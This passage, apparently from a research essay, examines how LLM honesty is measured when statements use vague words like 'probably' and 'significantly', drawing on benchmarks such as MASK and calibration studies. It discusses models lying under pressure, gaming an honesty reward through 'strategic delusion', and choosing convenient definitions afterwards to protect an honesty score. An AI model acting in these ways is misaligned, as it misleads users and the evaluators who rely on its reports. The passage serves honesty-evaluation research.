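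That last measure has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. Dividing by 9 would have given about 81%, or slightly more if some values had reached the cap. The model would then have appeared to overstate its confidence on this measure too.

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its sampled confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for this match and give extra weight to answers where it correctly judges how closely the two match. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. On its own, this reward would have a weakness similar to strategic delusion, because a model could earn it by giving the same wrong answer every time with complete confidence. The researchers also reward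 correct answers and calibration against the facts, which discourages this.

To measure an assistant's belief in a prediction by sampling, the evaluator first has to decide what words like "significant" mean. Suppose an assistant answers the hiring question 20 times, and 14 answers predict a significant fall, 4 a slight fall and 2 a rise. The assistant's confidence in a significant fall is 70% if "slight" contradicts "significant", and 90% if it doesn't.

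Answers can also agree even when the forecast is uncertain. An assistant that consistently puts the chance of a significant fall in hiring at 70% might say "hiring will probably fall significantly" all 20 times. The method would score its confidence as 100% and count "probably" as too cautious, even though the word fit its estimate. For forecasts, it makes more sense to ask for a probability each time and look at the average and spread.

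### Asking what it meant

Evans and colleagues suggest "truthfulness amplification", which means questioning AI systems about their earlier statements, for example by asking whether a trusted third party would judge a particular statement misleading. They also warn that without reliable tools for inspecting a system, evaluators can check its statements about itself only indirectly.

Some evidence suggests that follow-up questions can reveal whether a model was honest. After GPT-4o answered the MASK pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues asked it, outside its assigned role, whether it had been honest. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. The benchmark's labels matched human labels 86.4% of the time on a separate sample of 150 cases, so some of the mismatches with GPT-4o's replies were probably benchmark errors.

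If a model is asked which threshold it meant by "significantly", its answer is harder to check, because it may never have had one in mind. The same problem can affect "probably". Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models assigned a higher number to the same probability word when they believed the statement it was attached to. If the assistant has since read about layoffs, it might report that its "probably" meant 85%, when it would have said 70% at the time of the original statement.

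Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedging words consistently, even if the words mean something different to people. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they calculated a model's average sampled confidence when it used each word on one part of a set. They then measured how far that average was from the model's confidence when it used the same word elsewhere.

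GPT-5's average error was 11 points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on other sets. Across all the models, the errors were 8 to 16 points within a set and 12 to 29 points between sets. Most models seemed to rank the words fairly consistently, largely because of the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

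If a word's meaning changes this much between subjects, an evaluator can't apply a model's definition from one conversation to every "probably" it writes. It's better to ask the model what the word meant in a particular answer, but even then it may be working out a plausible meaning afterwards.

### How the criteria create or hide dishonesty

Two assistants both have the beliefs from the invented hiring example, in which the expected fall is 10%. Each tells a different student that hiring will "probably fall significantly", which the evaluator reads as a 70% chance. Assistant A's student asked whether graduates would notice any difference, and by "significantly" A means a fall of more than 5%. Assistant B's student said that only a fall of more than 20% would change her plans, so in that conversation "significantly" means more than 20%.

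The evaluator then asks both assistants for the probability of a fall above some threshold. They answer truthfully, and their answers are identical.

| Threshold in the evaluator's question | Reported probability | "Probably" looks | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fall | 84% | 14 points too low | looks cautious | exaggeration hidden |
| More than 5% | 69% | 1 point too high | judged correctly | exaggeration hidden |
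| More than 10% | 50% | 20 points too high | falsely accused | exaggeration understated |
| More than 20% | 16% | 54 points too high | falsely accused | judged correctly |

Assistant A is honest, but with a 20% threshold it appears to have said 70% while believing 16%. Assistant B really did say 70% while believing 16%, but a 5% threshold would make it appear honest. If the evaluator converted beliefs to yes or no, as MASK does, it would classify both assistants as honest at any threshold below 10% and as lying at any threshold above 10%.

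The effect is reversed for a prediction that hiring "probably won't fall significantly". A high threshold for "significantly" makes the prediction easier to believe, so it hides exaggeration, while a low threshold can make an honest speaker look dishonest.

MASK largely avoids this problem by using verifiable facts and excluding questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, so it would exclude the hiring prediction. A judge following its rules might also decide that Assistant B's "probably fall significantly" is too vague to answer whether there will be a 20% fall, and record an evasion rather than a lie.

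The effect on an honesty score could be large. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 statements are dishonest, and overly strict criteria make a fifth of the other 90 look dishonest. The evaluator would report 28 dishonest statements, an error of 18 percentage points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 11 points in their rate of lying on MASK.

That calculation is hypothetical. None of these studies measured how an honesty score changes across several precise versions of a model's own vague statements. Gani and colleagues varied the measure of confidence, and Liu and Cohan varied the subject. Ren and colleagues tried a stricter scoring rule that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, which raised GPT-4o's lying rate from 44.5% to 63.0%. These results show that honesty scores depend on the method, but they don't show how much the reading of "significantly" affects them.

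### Who should set the criteria

If the speaker set the criteria, Assistant A would say that it meant 5%, and its reported 69% would match its "probably". But Assistant B could also say that it meant 5%, and only the student's question shows that it didn't. In many conversations, the user never says what would count as significant.

A model could choose easy criteria, since Jiang and colleagues trained one to make its claims safer by making them less specific. Their result doesn't show that an assistant would do this to protect its record, but training that rewarded a good honesty score could encourage it. This would be easier than strategic delusion, because the model could keep its belief and change only the meaning of a word.

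Making the assistant state its threshold before it gives a number for "probably" prevents some of this, but Assistant B can still choose 5% at the start.

Someone else could choose the threshold instead, such as readers who see the whole conversation with "probably" removed. They would probably choose 20% for Assistant B, because its student named that figure. But they might choose 10% for Assistant A, which would make an honest speaker look 20 points too confident.

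I think it is best to report results under both sets of criteria. A large gap under the speaker's own criteria suggests the statement was insincere. If the gap is small under the speaker's criteria but large under the readers', the statement misled people, either because it was unclear or because the speaker chose a convenient definition afterwards. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be clear and not mislead people with true statements, but they leave those aims out of their narrower standard.

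An evaluator can look for convenient definitions by comparing the thresholds an assistant gives across many statements. If the assistant uses "significantly" consistently, it should give about the same threshold in similar contexts, whether it predicted that hiring would fall significantly or that it wouldn't. If it gives 5% in the first case and 20% in the second, each definition makes the prediction more likely to count as correct.

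Comparing two prose answers reduces the need for a threshold. The evaluator could ask the same hiring question with and without giving the assistant a reason to mislead, such as an instruction to promote a coding course. Suppose the assistant normally says that hiring will "probably fall significantly" but tells the course's customers that it "may dip slightly". The evaluator can see that these answers differ without deciding whether "significantly" means 5% or 20%. Both versions would need to be repeated several times because the wording also varies by chance. This test would still miss an assistant that exaggerates equally in both situations.
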